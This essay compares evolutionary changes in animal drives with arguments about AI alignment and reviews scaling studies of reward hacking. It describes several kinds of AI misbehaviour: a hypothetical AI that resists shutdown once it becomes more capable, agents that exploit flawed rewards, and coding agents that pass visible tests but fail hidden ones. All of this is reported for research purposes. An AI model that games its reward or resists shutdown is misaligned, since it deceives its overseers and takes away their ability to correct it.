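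In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025) tested one of these lines sooner after pairing and found that the missing receptor does matter. Normal females preferred their partner after six hours and normal males after five days. Voles without the receptor showed no preference at those times, but females did by one day and males by seven. Even then, when their partner was absent, they were friendlier to unfamiliar voles of the opposite sex than normal voles were. Friendships between voles of the same sex also formed more slowly and were less stable without the receptor, according to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*.

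These findings don't contradict the meadow vole experiment, which changed a different receptor, but they count against the idea that a single gene makes a vole monogamous. Adding one receptor can create a preference for a partner in the laboratory, and removing another delays the preference and makes it less exclusive. A motive supported by several mechanisms may be easy for mutations to adjust but hard for them to eliminate.

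Monogamy has also evolved at least 61 separate times in mammals, including at least 20 times in rodents, according to estimates cited in *Medial amygdala ERα expression influences monogamous behaviour of male prairie voles*. Ecology may explain why closely related species differ. According to *The neural circuits of monogamous behavior*, prairie voles live where food and good territories are sparse, which may favour staying with one mate, while meadow voles have plenty of both.

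### Sixty years of breeding tame foxes

The vole and deer mouse studies compare the results of evolution, whereas researchers in the Russian farm-fox experiment recorded selection as it happened. The geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the experiment in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. In each generation, his team bred only about 5% of males and 20% of females, choosing those friendliest to people (*Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*). They occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

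At first, most of the foxes were aggressive or afraid when a person reached towards them, though a few were more curious. Several generations later, foxes in the selected line sought out human contact (*Human Social Evolution*). They also had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, and their adrenal glands, which produce it, responded less strongly (*Being a Dog*). The hypothalamus controls this hormonal response, so selection had altered the output of one of the main motivational regions.

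A standard formula from animal breeding shows why such a change can be so fast:

R = h²S

Here R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, and h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on. If tameness scores follow a bell curve, breeding from the top 5% of males and 20% of females gives an S of about 1.7 standard deviations. If h² were 0.3, a value invented for illustration, the average would rise by about half a standard deviation per generation. If heritability and the spread of scores stayed the same, after six generations the average fox would be as tame as the tamest one in a thousand of the original population. The 130 founders probably included no fox that tame. Selection can produce one without new mutations by combining gene variants that were scattered among different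 animals.

Critics object that the founders were not wild. Their ancestors included foxes from Prince Edward Island in Canada, which breeders valued for their fur and their ability to reproduce in captivity (*Fear and Foxes*). *Human Social Evolution* puts their time in captivity at about 50 years, and *Being a Dog* reports more than 50 generations of selection for docility. The first few generations in Russia therefore show how quickly breeders could change a population that was already partly tame. But even counting the earlier farm generations, the whole change took only about a hundred generations, which is very fast by evolutionary standards.

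The experiment is also famous for the floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts that appeared in the tame foxes, traits known together as the domestication syndrome. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for a common syndrome across species problematic. This criticism concerns the foxes' bodies more than their behaviour, so it casts little doubt on the change in how they respond to people.

It is less clear what changed in their brains. Some researchers attribute tameness to a smaller limbic system. But in 2021, Erin Hecht and colleagues reported that the tame foxes' brains had not shrunk. Both the tame foxes and a line the Russian team had bred for aggression had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes. If selection for opposite temperaments can affect brain volume in a similar way, volume is a poor guide to what an animal wants.

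### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos separated 0.8 to 2.5 million years ago, according to *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Variation as a Proximate Base*. Male chimpanzees compete for rank, dominate females, patrol the borders of their territory, and sometimes kill members of other communities. Bonobo males and females share dominance, unrelated females form strong bonds, and meetings between groups are usually peaceful. *Unpeeling the layers of language* qualifies this contrast, citing newer data on variation within each species and anecdotal reports of attempted infanticide among bonobos.

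The amygdala might be involved. Stimpson and colleagues reported in 2016 that nerve fibres carrying serotonin, a transmitter that affects aggression and anxiety, are about twice as dense in the bonobo amygdala as in the chimpanzee's. Human data complicate the idea that more of these fibres make an ape more peaceful. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, are often unusually sociable, even with strangers. *Serotonergic innervation of the amygdala is increased in autism spectrum disorder* found that they tend to have fewer of these fibres than other people, although the difference just missed statistical significance in the two nuclei where it came closest (p = 0.051). Sociability is not the same trait as peacefulness, but fibre density evidently does not predict temperament in any simple way.

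Bonobos and chimpanzees also differ in where their brains have receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin. Nobody has altered the distribution of these receptors in apes to see how behaviour changes, as Lim and colleagues did in voles, so the evidence from apes is only correlational.

Bonobos and chimpanzees could also behave differently even if their drives are similar. *Plasma Testosterone and Androstenedione Levels Follow the Same Sex-Specific Patterns* suggests that female bonobos may gain influence through bonds with each other rather than aggression against males. A male bonobo might be as inclined to attack as a male chimpanzee but hold back because the females would unite against him. Raising both species in the same social conditions would help separate these explanations, but that is hardly practical with great apes.

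### What changed in humans

Humans form long-term bonds with partners, tolerate strangers in large numbers and cooperate with people they are not related to. Chimpanzees do much less of this. The human and chimpanzee lineages split at least twice as long ago as those of chimpanzees and bonobos, so there was time for drives to change. But it is hard to show that they did, because changes in cognition and culture could also explain these differences.

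The evidence on long-term bonds consists mostly of parallels with voles. *Plasma Testosterone and Androstenedione Levels Follow the Same Sex-Specific Patterns* reports that reward regions of the human brain have oxytocin receptors but those of chimpanzees do not, which resembles the difference between prairie and montane voles. Humans and bonobos are also more alike than either is to chimpanzees in a stretch of repetitive DNA near the vasopressin receptor gene (*AVPR1A RS3 and relationship maintenance processes in newlywed couples*).

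Both parallels are weaker than they look. Prairie voles bond even without oxytocin receptors, so the presence of these receptors in human reward regions does not explain human bonds. The length of the repetitive DNA does not reliably predict behaviour even within prairie voles. Bonobos have the more human-like version of this DNA, yet they do not live in lasting pairs. The human reward circuit plausibly came to value a particular partner more highly, but nobody has shown that these genetic and receptor differences are responsible.

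The best-known explanation for human tolerance is self-domestication, the proposal that human groups punished or excluded their most aggressive members for long enough to make the species tamer, much as Belyaev's team did to foxes through selective breeding. Supporters point to the shorter faces and smaller teeth of modern humans, which resemble changes in domesticated animals. But *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* disputes that tameness causes such changes in animals. If tameness does not cause them, shorter faces in human fossils are not evidence that humans became less aggressive.

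*Human Social Evolution: Self-Domestication or Self-Control?* presents two alternatives in its subtitle that differ on whether human motivation changed. If people became tamer as foxes did, the drive to attack is weaker or harder to trigger in humans than in their ancestors. If they became better at controlling themselves, the drive could be as strong as ever but restrained by a larger prefrontal cortex, which would fit the idea that evolution scaled up cognition and left motivation alone.

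A weaker drive toward aggression and stronger self-control would each make people more peaceful in everyday life, and both changes may well have happened. People with poor self-control, such as small children and some patients with frontal damage, could help show whether the drive weakened. They should be milder than an ape in a similar position if it did, and about as easily provoked if it didn't. A fair version of this test would be difficult, because children also learn from birth how the people around them behave.

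The denser dopamine fibres in the human nucleus accumbens are some independent evidence that human motivation changed, but they do not show which motive changed. Humans and chimpanzees differ in both behaviour and reward circuits, but any specific account of how one difference led to the other is conjecture.

### The same drives with different settings

We can't safely infer unchanged motivation from a conserved circuit, as these animal cases and the hibernating squirrel's lost appetite show. Different species of deer mice have the same escape pathway but run at different levels of threat. Prairie and meadow voles have the same dopamine circuit, but a mate influences it far more in prairie voles. The tame foxes approach a person who would have frightened their ancestors. The layout of these animals' brains would not have been enough to predict any of these differences.

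A defender of the claim can reply that none of these animals gained or lost a drive. Both species of deer mouse freeze at weak threats and flee from strong ones. They and house mice have a similar set of defensive behaviours, according to *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice*. Some of the untreated meadow voles preferred their partner, and a few of the original foxes were curious about people. Hopi Hoekstra, who helped lead the deer mouse study, says in VIB's *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts* that natural selection often adjusts existing circuits instead of building new ones. On this view, evolution changes the strength and triggers of each drive, but the list of drives stays nearly the same.

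This version of the claim is much easier to defend. Hunger, fear, aggression, sex and parental care occur in essentially all mammals, and it is hard to name a human drive with no recognisable relative in other species. This version also explains how monogamy could evolve dozens of times, if each lineage only had to combine existing systems for sex, reward and recognising individuals. PBS's *Does A Universal Genetic Recipe for Monogamy Exist?* describes a shared pattern of gene activity across monogamous vertebrates, with a lot of variation between species and even individuals.

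Whether evolution has changed the list of drives depends partly on how finely we divide them. Panksepp's seven systems do not include a drive to stay with one particular mate, so prairie and meadow voles have the same drives on his list. If we count pair bonding as a separate drive, prairie voles have one that most meadow voles do not express. Researchers have no agreed rule for deciding when a change to an existing drive is large enough to count as a new one.

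The choice of species also makes studies more likely to find a stable list of drives. Researchers compare close relatives because their brains are similar enough to trace a difference to one region, but close relatives have had little time to evolve new drives. Chen and Macosko expect that new types of neuron might support new drives over longer periods. Some human hypothalamic neurons have no clear match in the mouse and could be an example, but nobody knows whether any of them serves a new drive.

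Even if the list of drives never changed, their settings would still decide which drive wins when two conflict, and those settings can change very fast. Chen and Macosko expect drives to evolve more slowly than the cortex, which may be true of new drives. But the human cortex took millions of years to outgrow the chimpanzee's, while the foxes lost their fear of people in about a hundred generations at most. The comparison isn't quite fair, because breeders select much more strongly than nature usually does, and they might have enlarged the foxes' brains just as quickly if they had tried. Still, nothing in the foxes, voles or deer mice suggests that motivation is especially resistant to selection.

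## What writers on AI infer from the pattern

Some writers on AI predict from human evolution that very capable AI systems will abandon the aims their developers trained into them, while others predict from the same history that the systems will keep them. They disagree about alignment, meaning how closely a system's aims match what its designers intended. These writers agree on most of the biology, but they compare it to different parts of AI development.

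Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) compares evolution to the training of an AI system. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) instead compares it to the whole technology industry, including AI research. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) compares it to a search over possible designs for a learning system, a kind of search that AI developers do little of. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) reviews the debate and proposes treating the genome as source code.

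The table also includes Chen and Macosko, who use Byrnes's division between learning and steering. A dash means the writer names no clear counterpart.

| | Evolution | Genome | Subcortical drives | Lifetime learning | Cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Training | – | Goals that training produces | – | – |
| Cannell | Technology industry and AI research | – | Reward function | Training | – |
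| Pope | Search over designs and settings | Design of the learner | Reward signals during training | Training | – |
| Byrnes | At most, automated search over a few settings | Source code | Reward function | Training | Learning algorithm |
| Chen and Macosko | – | – | Reward function | Training on data | Network that grows by adding parameters |

The entry for drives matters most because Soares and Byrnes classify hunger differently. Soares treats it as a product of evolution, so he asks whether it matches what evolution selected for. Byrnes treats it as part of the code that exists before any learning begins, so he asks what a learner will come to want when that code rewards it. An AI system could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

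Other writers draw the analogy differently. *Biomimetic alignment* compares people to an animal's genes and AI to its brain. Tomer Barak, in *Alignment as Neural Integration*, treats AI as a new layer of cortex that should stay responsive to human motives. A reply to Barak objects that the cortex and the drives share a body, so neither can survive without the other, whereas an advanced AI might run a civilisation with no people in it. This is a good reason not to take much comfort from how well the cortex and the drives cooperate.

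### Soares and Yudkowsky: ability outruns alignment

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, start from inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for fitness and nothing else.
2. It did not give them a desire for fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which worked well enough in their surroundings.
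3. Human reasoning later proved useful far outside those surroundings. People landed on the Moon, although selection had never favoured good rocket engineers.
4. People can now understand fitness, but most have not made it their aim. They use condoms and eat for pleasure.
5. Training also shapes an AI system in a limited range of situations. Once its abilities extend far beyond them, its good behaviour probably won't.

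Soares calls this last step a "sharp left turn". Yudkowsky, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, explains why abilities should generalise beyond training better than the intended aims do. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which training can correct, but there is no error for training to correct when an aim produces the right behaviour in every training example and the wrong behaviour only elsewhere.

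Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains an AI to let operators remove it from video games. The AI also learns to answer moral questions correctly, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI understands that it cannot achieve its aims if someone switches it off, and it starts to resist.

This argument depends on only part of the claim that evolution left motivation alone. Human drives must have persisted as reasoning grew, without becoming a desire for fitness, but they could have changed a great deal in other ways. Premise 4 would still be true if our ancestors became much tamer or more attached to their partners after the split from chimpanzees.

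A bigger problem for the comparison is that drives can change quickly. Breeders made foxes tame in at most about a hundred generations, and modern contraception has existed for only a few. If people with a stronger desire for children keep having more of them, that desire may spread. An AI developer can also resume training after a failure if the system still allows it, though Soares doubts that it would.

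One reply to Soares accepts that accurate thinking has a common logic and that the determined pursuit of goals has another, but questions the claim in premise 5 that an AI would acquire both at about the same time. If scientific ability came much earlier, people could use the AI before it began to resist shutdown. Soares would need to show that the two abilities are closely linked, and human evolution is only one example.

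Alignment could also lag behind ability for a reason that does not depend on the comparison with human evolution. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that training neural networks favours simple solutions, and that this preference helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps aligned behaviour.

### Sotala, Cannell and Millidge: reasons for optimism

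An optimist can start from the fact that people still want much of what their drives reward. Byrnes attributes an encouraging interpretation of human history to the writer Kaj Sotala:

1. People had innate drives for sweet food, sex and other things long before modern technology.
2. Their knowledge and power have since grown enormously.
3. They still like sweet food, sex and eating when they are hungry.
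4. So a fixed set of rewards can keep influencing a learner as it becomes far more capable.

This argument depends on drives having stayed much the same. If they changed substantially, a taste people have today might come from a recently altered drive rather than an old one that kept its influence.

Byrnes's version of the story also starts too late to show that an old core kept control of a larger cortex. It begins 100,000 years ago, when people already had essentially modern brains, and since then human knowledge has grown but the cortex has not. Showing that the core kept control would require comparing humans with their smaller-brained ancestors. Living apes are the best available substitutes, and the evidence from them suggests that some drives changed during human evolution.

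Cannell avoids this difficulty by judging evolution's success by how well a species replicates:

1. Evolution gave human brains the ability to learn and plan much faster than genes can change.
2. If this usually made a species stop reproducing, there should be traces of intelligent species that died out.
3. There are no such traces, and humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species.
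4. Evolution therefore kept human aims sufficiently aligned through a huge increase in ability, so developers might do the same with AI.

Cannell thinks evolution adapted the brain's protections against misalignment alongside its new abilities. He does not claim that an old core stayed fixed, so evidence that drives changed substantially would fit his argument. But it would also make the lesson for AI harder to apply, because developers would have to keep revising a system's aims as it improved.

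Critics of Cannell reply that natural selection favours genes that spread themselves, not whatever makes a species numerous. Suppose a gene slightly reduces its carriers' number of offspring but helps everyone else in the species have more. The species would grow, but the gene would become rarer and eventually disappear. Most people do badly at spreading their own genes. Few men compete to donate sperm, for example, although it would be an efficient way to have many children.

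Cannell answers that individual failures are part of how selection works and that only the result for the species matters. His critics use a different measure, but his evidence is weak even by his own measure. Humans are a single case, and he acknowledges that nobody would be here to discuss it if our ancestors had died out. The lack of traces of extinct civilisations might also be explained by such intelligence rarely evolving.

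Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, is equally optimistic but barely uses the biology:

1. It is generally easier to judge a result than to produce it. Checking a proof, for example, is usually easier than finding one.
2. Developers often train an AI with a reward model, a component that predicts how people would rate an answer. It can be a small addition to a much larger network and still work well.
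3. Young children know what they want long before they are any good at getting it.
4. Language models learn about human values from the enormous amount that people have written about them.
5. An AI's ability to judge outcomes by human values should therefore extend at least as far as its ability to bring them about.

Millidge adds that an AI unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad. This caution is easier than working out how to act successfully in an uncertain world.

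Only the third premise concerns human motivation, and it describes how children develop, not how drives evolved. The argument would be just as strong if human drives had nothing in common with a chimpanzee's. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge also treats people as proof that intelligent agents can be aligned to some moral code. That argument requires people to have moral values now, whatever drives their ancestors had.

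Millidge gives a good reason to expect AI to understand human values, but a much weaker reason to expect it to adopt them. Soares had already written that a model's success on moral questions is not much evidence about alignment, because a system can know what people want and pursue something else. Millidge concedes that it is not fully clear how to instil values in an agent. A powerful system trained to get high scores from a much weaker reward model might also find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

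### Chen, Macosko and Marblestone: AI lacks a rich set of drives

Chen and Macosko draw a practical lesson from the contrast between learning and steering regions:

1. Evolution increased the capacity of the learning regions mainly by adding copies of the same units.
2. Developers improve language models in a similar way, by adding parameters, data and training time.
3. The brain also has many opposing drives that keep each other in check.
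4. Developers usually add human preferences late, by training a finished network on people's judgements of its answers.
5. Alignment may therefore be difficult partly because AI systems lack anything like the brain's elaborate reward function.

In an essay in *Asterisk*, Marblestone makes a similar point about AI research. He thinks the field has largely worked out how to build networks and how they should learn from errors, but has neglected what signals should train them. An animal cannot learn from a reward for surviving to old age, because the signal would come too late. Evolution instead produced rewards for many smaller things, such as warmth, play and exploration.

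This position requires drives to be numerous and specific, but not old. Marblestone would like researchers to compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which is possible only because drives change. The experiments on prairie and meadow voles, in which one added receptor made males prefer a partner, show what such comparisons can reveal.

However, people have a rich set of drives and still take the kind of shortcuts to reward that Chen and Macosko want to prevent in AI. They describe how people seek out refined sugar, addictive drugs and social media, which activate innate rewards without the benefits that once came with them. They compare this to an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but instead circled to collect power-ups, which scored more points. If thousands of types of steering neuron have not protected people from such shortcuts, adding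 more drives to an AI may not protect it either. The evolved set also includes drives to attack and dominate, which would be undesirable in an AI.

A commenter on Byrnes's review disputes that AI is short of guidance, pointing out that language models learn from millions of anecdotes, court decisions and philosophy books, which describe human preferences in far more detail than a few innate desires could. Chen and Macosko could answer that this material teaches a model what people want without giving it any reason to care, a gap that also weakens Millidge's argument.

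Marblestone writes that if large language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety. He also warns that whatever steers a human brain might not steer a superintelligence.

### Pope: evolution is the wrong comparison

Pope rejects predictions about AI from the mismatch between human values and genetic fitness:

1. Evolution changes how brains learn, and each brain then does its own learning during a lifetime.
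2. In most animals, death erases what an individual has learned. Human culture allows some of it to pass to the next generation.
3. The sudden growth in human ability came from removing this bottleneck.
4. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training the network itself, so they have no comparable bottleneck to remove.
5. People today are not ancient humans put into new surroundings. Each person learns from birth in the modern world.
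6. Human evolution is therefore not an example of a trained system whose aims failed when its situation changed.

A rough calculation shows how large Pope thinks the bottleneck was. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learned survived in their culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The calculation treats an update in one brain as equal to a generation of selection, so the exact figure means little, but culture is certainly much faster.

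Pope's argument requires only that innate rewards shape learning during a person's life, so it would hold even if those rewards had changed substantially since our ancestors split from chimpanzees. He considers lifetime learning a more useful comparison for AI than evolution, so the brain may still be informative. But if the history of our species is such weak evidence about AI, it supports neither Cannell's use of human success as reassurance nor Soares's use of contraception as a warning.

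Pope allows for rapid progress if AI systems improve AI research or gather their own training data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that Pope thinks humans made their leap through these same mechanisms. Pope expects a smaller leap in AI and thinks developers could experiment along the way. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent improvements in AI, and expects none of the improvements to ruin any of the techniques. That is reassuring about ordinary engineering changes, but none of the eleven improvements gave an AI the ability to learn on its own for years.

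Others would keep the comparison with evolution but replace natural selection with selective breeding. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding, because breeders select for good behaviour in the situations they observe. The Russian foxes suit this comparison well, because the breeders could check for friendliness in every generation. But a breeder can't tell from a fox's friendliness in a farm pen how it would behave after escaping.

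### Byrnes: supervision and autonomy

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but still expects trouble. He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants them to spread their genes, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in Africa, leaves, and returns today.

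The drives Ev gave people still influence them, but in ways she would not have expected. People satisfy their curiosity with video games and their social instincts partly with puppies and virtual friends. They take drugs to suppress their appetite. Byrnes concludes that programmers who carefully choose an AI's rewards could be just as surprised by what it ends up wanting.

His argument can be set out in the same form as the others:

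1. Innate rewards shape what a learner wants, but do not determine it in detail.
2. A learner that keeps producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them will create situations its designer did not foresee.
3. In those situations, the same rewards can lead to very different aims.
4. An AI that learns in this way without close supervision may therefore develop aims that its designers did not expect.

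Byrnes assumes that human drives stay fixed after Ev leaves. Earlier changes would not affect his argument. If drives have changed since then, some of Ev's surprises might have come from those changes instead of new opportunities, but video games and modern drugs are too recent for changed drives to explain much.

Byrnes thinks the optimists and pessimists disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. Millidge and Pope describe systems that learn from human feedback, which people can give on each new option. Soares imagines a system that keeps finding new options after people have lost track of what it is doing. Each side could be right about the systems it has in mind.

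It therefore matters how long people will stay involved. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not do much open-ended learning on their own, and noted that AI had not yet independently proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture. AI has since proved several, but a proof alone would not meet his test. He also requires a system to keep revising a lasting store of knowledge and to judge ideas in subjects that have no check as reliable as a mathematical proof checker.

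Byrnes considers several ways an autonomous AI might still turn out well. It might use its abilities only on the technical problems people give it. He is unsure whether developers could ensure that, and doubts it would be enough, since people sometimes ask for dangerous things. Governments fund risky research on viruses, for example, and an obedient AI would help. Developers might also use tools that show what happens inside a network to shape its motives directly, which Ev could not do. Byrnes considers this possible but leans towards pessimism.

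He also describes an option close to what Chen and Macosko have in mind. Developers could give AI systems social and moral drives like those of humans, then accept whatever the systems come to value after learning and reflection. People already do something similar when they leave the future to their children. But developers would first have to know which drives make people care about each other, and neuroscientists do not yet know this.

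### Two standards of alignment

Much of the disagreement comes from judging human behaviour by two different standards. A person's aims can match or fail to match genetic fitness, and they can match or fail to match the drives that evolution produced. The same behaviour often gets opposite verdicts:

| Behaviour | Judged by genetic fitness | Judged by innate drives |
|---|---|---|
| Using contraception | Usually a failure | A success for sexual desire |
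| Raising a puppy instead of a child | A failure | A success for the drive to care |
| Taking a drug to suppress appetite | Possibly a success, if it improves health | A failure for hunger |

Soares, Sotala and Cannell can all accept that people use contraception and still enjoy sex, but they judge these facts by different standards. Soares judges by fitness, so contraception looks like a warning. Sotala, as Byrnes presents his argument, judges by drives, so the persistence of sexual desire looks encouraging. Cannell also uses fitness but measures it by the success of the species, so the same history looks like good news.

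A discussion in *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe to...* distinguishes two gaps people might mean, one between evolution and human values and the other between the human reward system and human values. It also notes that evolution produced human values without aiming at them. An AI's aims could probably drift from its training in the same way, but the AI would be unlikely to end up with human values by accident.

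AI developers face both gaps. The reward function has to capture what they intend, and the trained system has to adopt aims that fit the reward function. Developers often call these problems outer alignment and inner alignment. Contraception is an example of the first, because drives that once promoted fitness no longer do so reliably. The persistence of hunger and affection is evidence about the second, so it can't show that a developer would choose the right rewards.

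The pattern is limited even as evidence about inner alignment, because the human brain keeps generating reward and punishment signals throughout life, while developers generally stop rewarding a language model when its training ends. People may still like sugar partly because eating it keeps rewarding them. A model's aims have to persist after training without that reinforcement.

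## Whether AI systems change with scale as the pattern predicts

Developers can train the same kind of AI system at many sizes and compare the results, which nobody can do with human ancestors. If trained systems follow the pattern that some people see in brain evolution, two things should happen:

1. When the reward stays the same, a more capable learner exploits its flaws more. People did something like this when they learned to refine sugar and prevent pregnancy.
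2. When developers scale a model up, its knowledge changes much more than its dispositions, meaning what it tends to prefer and do when it has a choice.

The evidence on flawed rewards is mixed. Dispositions seem to change with scale more than the pattern predicts, although researchers cannot yet measure them very well.

### Larger agents with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately gave AI agents flawed rewards in four simulated settings: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions earn reward. For each setting, the researchers defined a true reward, which captured what they wanted, and at least one proxy reward that differed from it. They trained agents on nine such proxies,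 varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents by the true reward.

In one traffic simulation, the team wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which briefly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway could then keep moving, so average speed rose, but the stopped car never completed its journey.

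Larger networks earned less true reward under five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases, the drop came suddenly at a certain size, so it would have been hard to predict from smaller networks' results. Drops were more common when the proxy left out a goal or replaced it with a different one (three of four proxies) than when it included the right goals but gave them the wrong weights (one of four).

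Greater ability was sometimes harmless. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, but one proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew more skilfully and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so their true score generally rose too. Under another Riverraid proxy, larger networks did not lower the true score, but longer training eventually did. Longer training, and not only a larger network, can therefore make a learner better at exploiting a reward.

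As in Byrnes's picture of the brain, these agents' reward came from a fixed rule outside the learner, so making the learner larger did not change what it was rewarded for.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Nobody can write a simple rule for what makes an answer helpful, so developers of language models often train a reward model on people's judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a system optimises too hard against such a model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models to predict the results. They treated the large model's score as the true reward and the smaller model's score as a proxy for it.

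The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

- R is the average true reward, measured from the starting model's average, which counts as zero.
- d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how much the chosen answers differ, as a distribution, from those the starting model would normally give. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.
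- α is the rate at which true reward rises with d at the start.
- β determines how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel that gain as selection favours increasingly unusual answers.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward R is 0.75 at d = 1. It peaks at d = 2, where R = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and returns to zero at d = 4, where R = 4 × (1 − 1) = 0. Picking the best of about 147 answers would therefore give the highest true reward, while picking the best of about 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer.

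Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests of up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with β log d in place of βd fitted better.

They also varied the size of the reward model. Larger reward models had a lower β, so a system could optimise against them for longer before the true reward fell. This gives some support to Chen and Macosko's view that AI needs a more elaborate reward function. But larger reward models are not always more robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the reward. On most types of exploit, a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several with 3 to 8 billion. Those models came from different developers, so their training data may matter more than their size.

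### Does a larger language model exploit its reward more?

Gao and colleagues briefly tested this by optimising language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger model gave better answers before optimisation and gained less from it. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for both models, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same. So the larger model did not exploit the reward more, contrary to what Pan and colleagues found in most of their settings.

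The results may differ for several reasons. A fivefold difference in size is small compared with the range Pan and colleagues tested. The two language models also started out behaving sensibly because they had already learned to imitate good answers, whereas a traffic agent has to learn everything through reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

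Two sizes are limited evidence, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later cited the result to help justify its choice of language model.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provided a closer test. It trained language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using the same weak AI grader to check each answer against a list of criteria. All three models reached similar scores from the weak grader. A separate reference panel scored the larger models higher, but the share of the weak grader's newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three. The larger models did better work but still exploited the grader about as much as the smaller ones, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' results.

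Other studies found that more capable models exploit flaws less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward, decreases as models grow to 32 billion parameters. Even the best combination of size, reward and data left a rate of 11.9%. Training with a reward that depended only on the outcome still made models worse on average at the largest size, while a better reward improved them on average at every size.

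*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. These methods also led to over-optimisation, and smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. A less capable model may exploit a flaw because it has not learned anything better.

Comparisons of finished models show a similar trend, but they are weaker evidence because the models had different training and rewards. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents tests they could see and then checked their programs with hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. The stronger agents did much better than the weaker ones on the hidden tests, but even the best scored lower on these than on the visible tests.

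*EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time. Rates fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, but o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on the ambiguous problems, of which there were only nine. The paper could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks.

Results on task length support that possibility. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents exploited flaws more often as tasks got longer, and the rate rose more steeply for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The sharpest rise came at the first step that agents could not check themselves. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0.0% in all four groups of tasks. Evidently, what a developer rewards and corrects during training can outweigh any general effect of capability.

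### When ability makes a flawed reward worse

The results probably conflict because capability helps with both honest work and cheating. In the traffic simulation, even a small network could merge a car, so extra capability mainly helped larger networks find a better exploit. In a difficult programming task, writing code that passes only the visible tests may be easier than building a program that works, and a more capable model needs that shortcut less. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying the difficulty of the exploit and the honest solution separately.

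The effect of a reward's mistakes also depends on which answers it gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared rewards that ranked the best answers in reverse with rewards that did the same for the worst answers. Mistakes about the best answers did little harm under weak optimisation but made performance collapse under strong optimisation. A system that is good at finding high scores soon produces the answers that such a reward gets wrong, and rarely produces bad ones.

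*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a stronger version of the prediction under certain assumptions. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy will do catastrophically badly unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The same kind of proxy can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected proxy reward, which a trained language model may not do.

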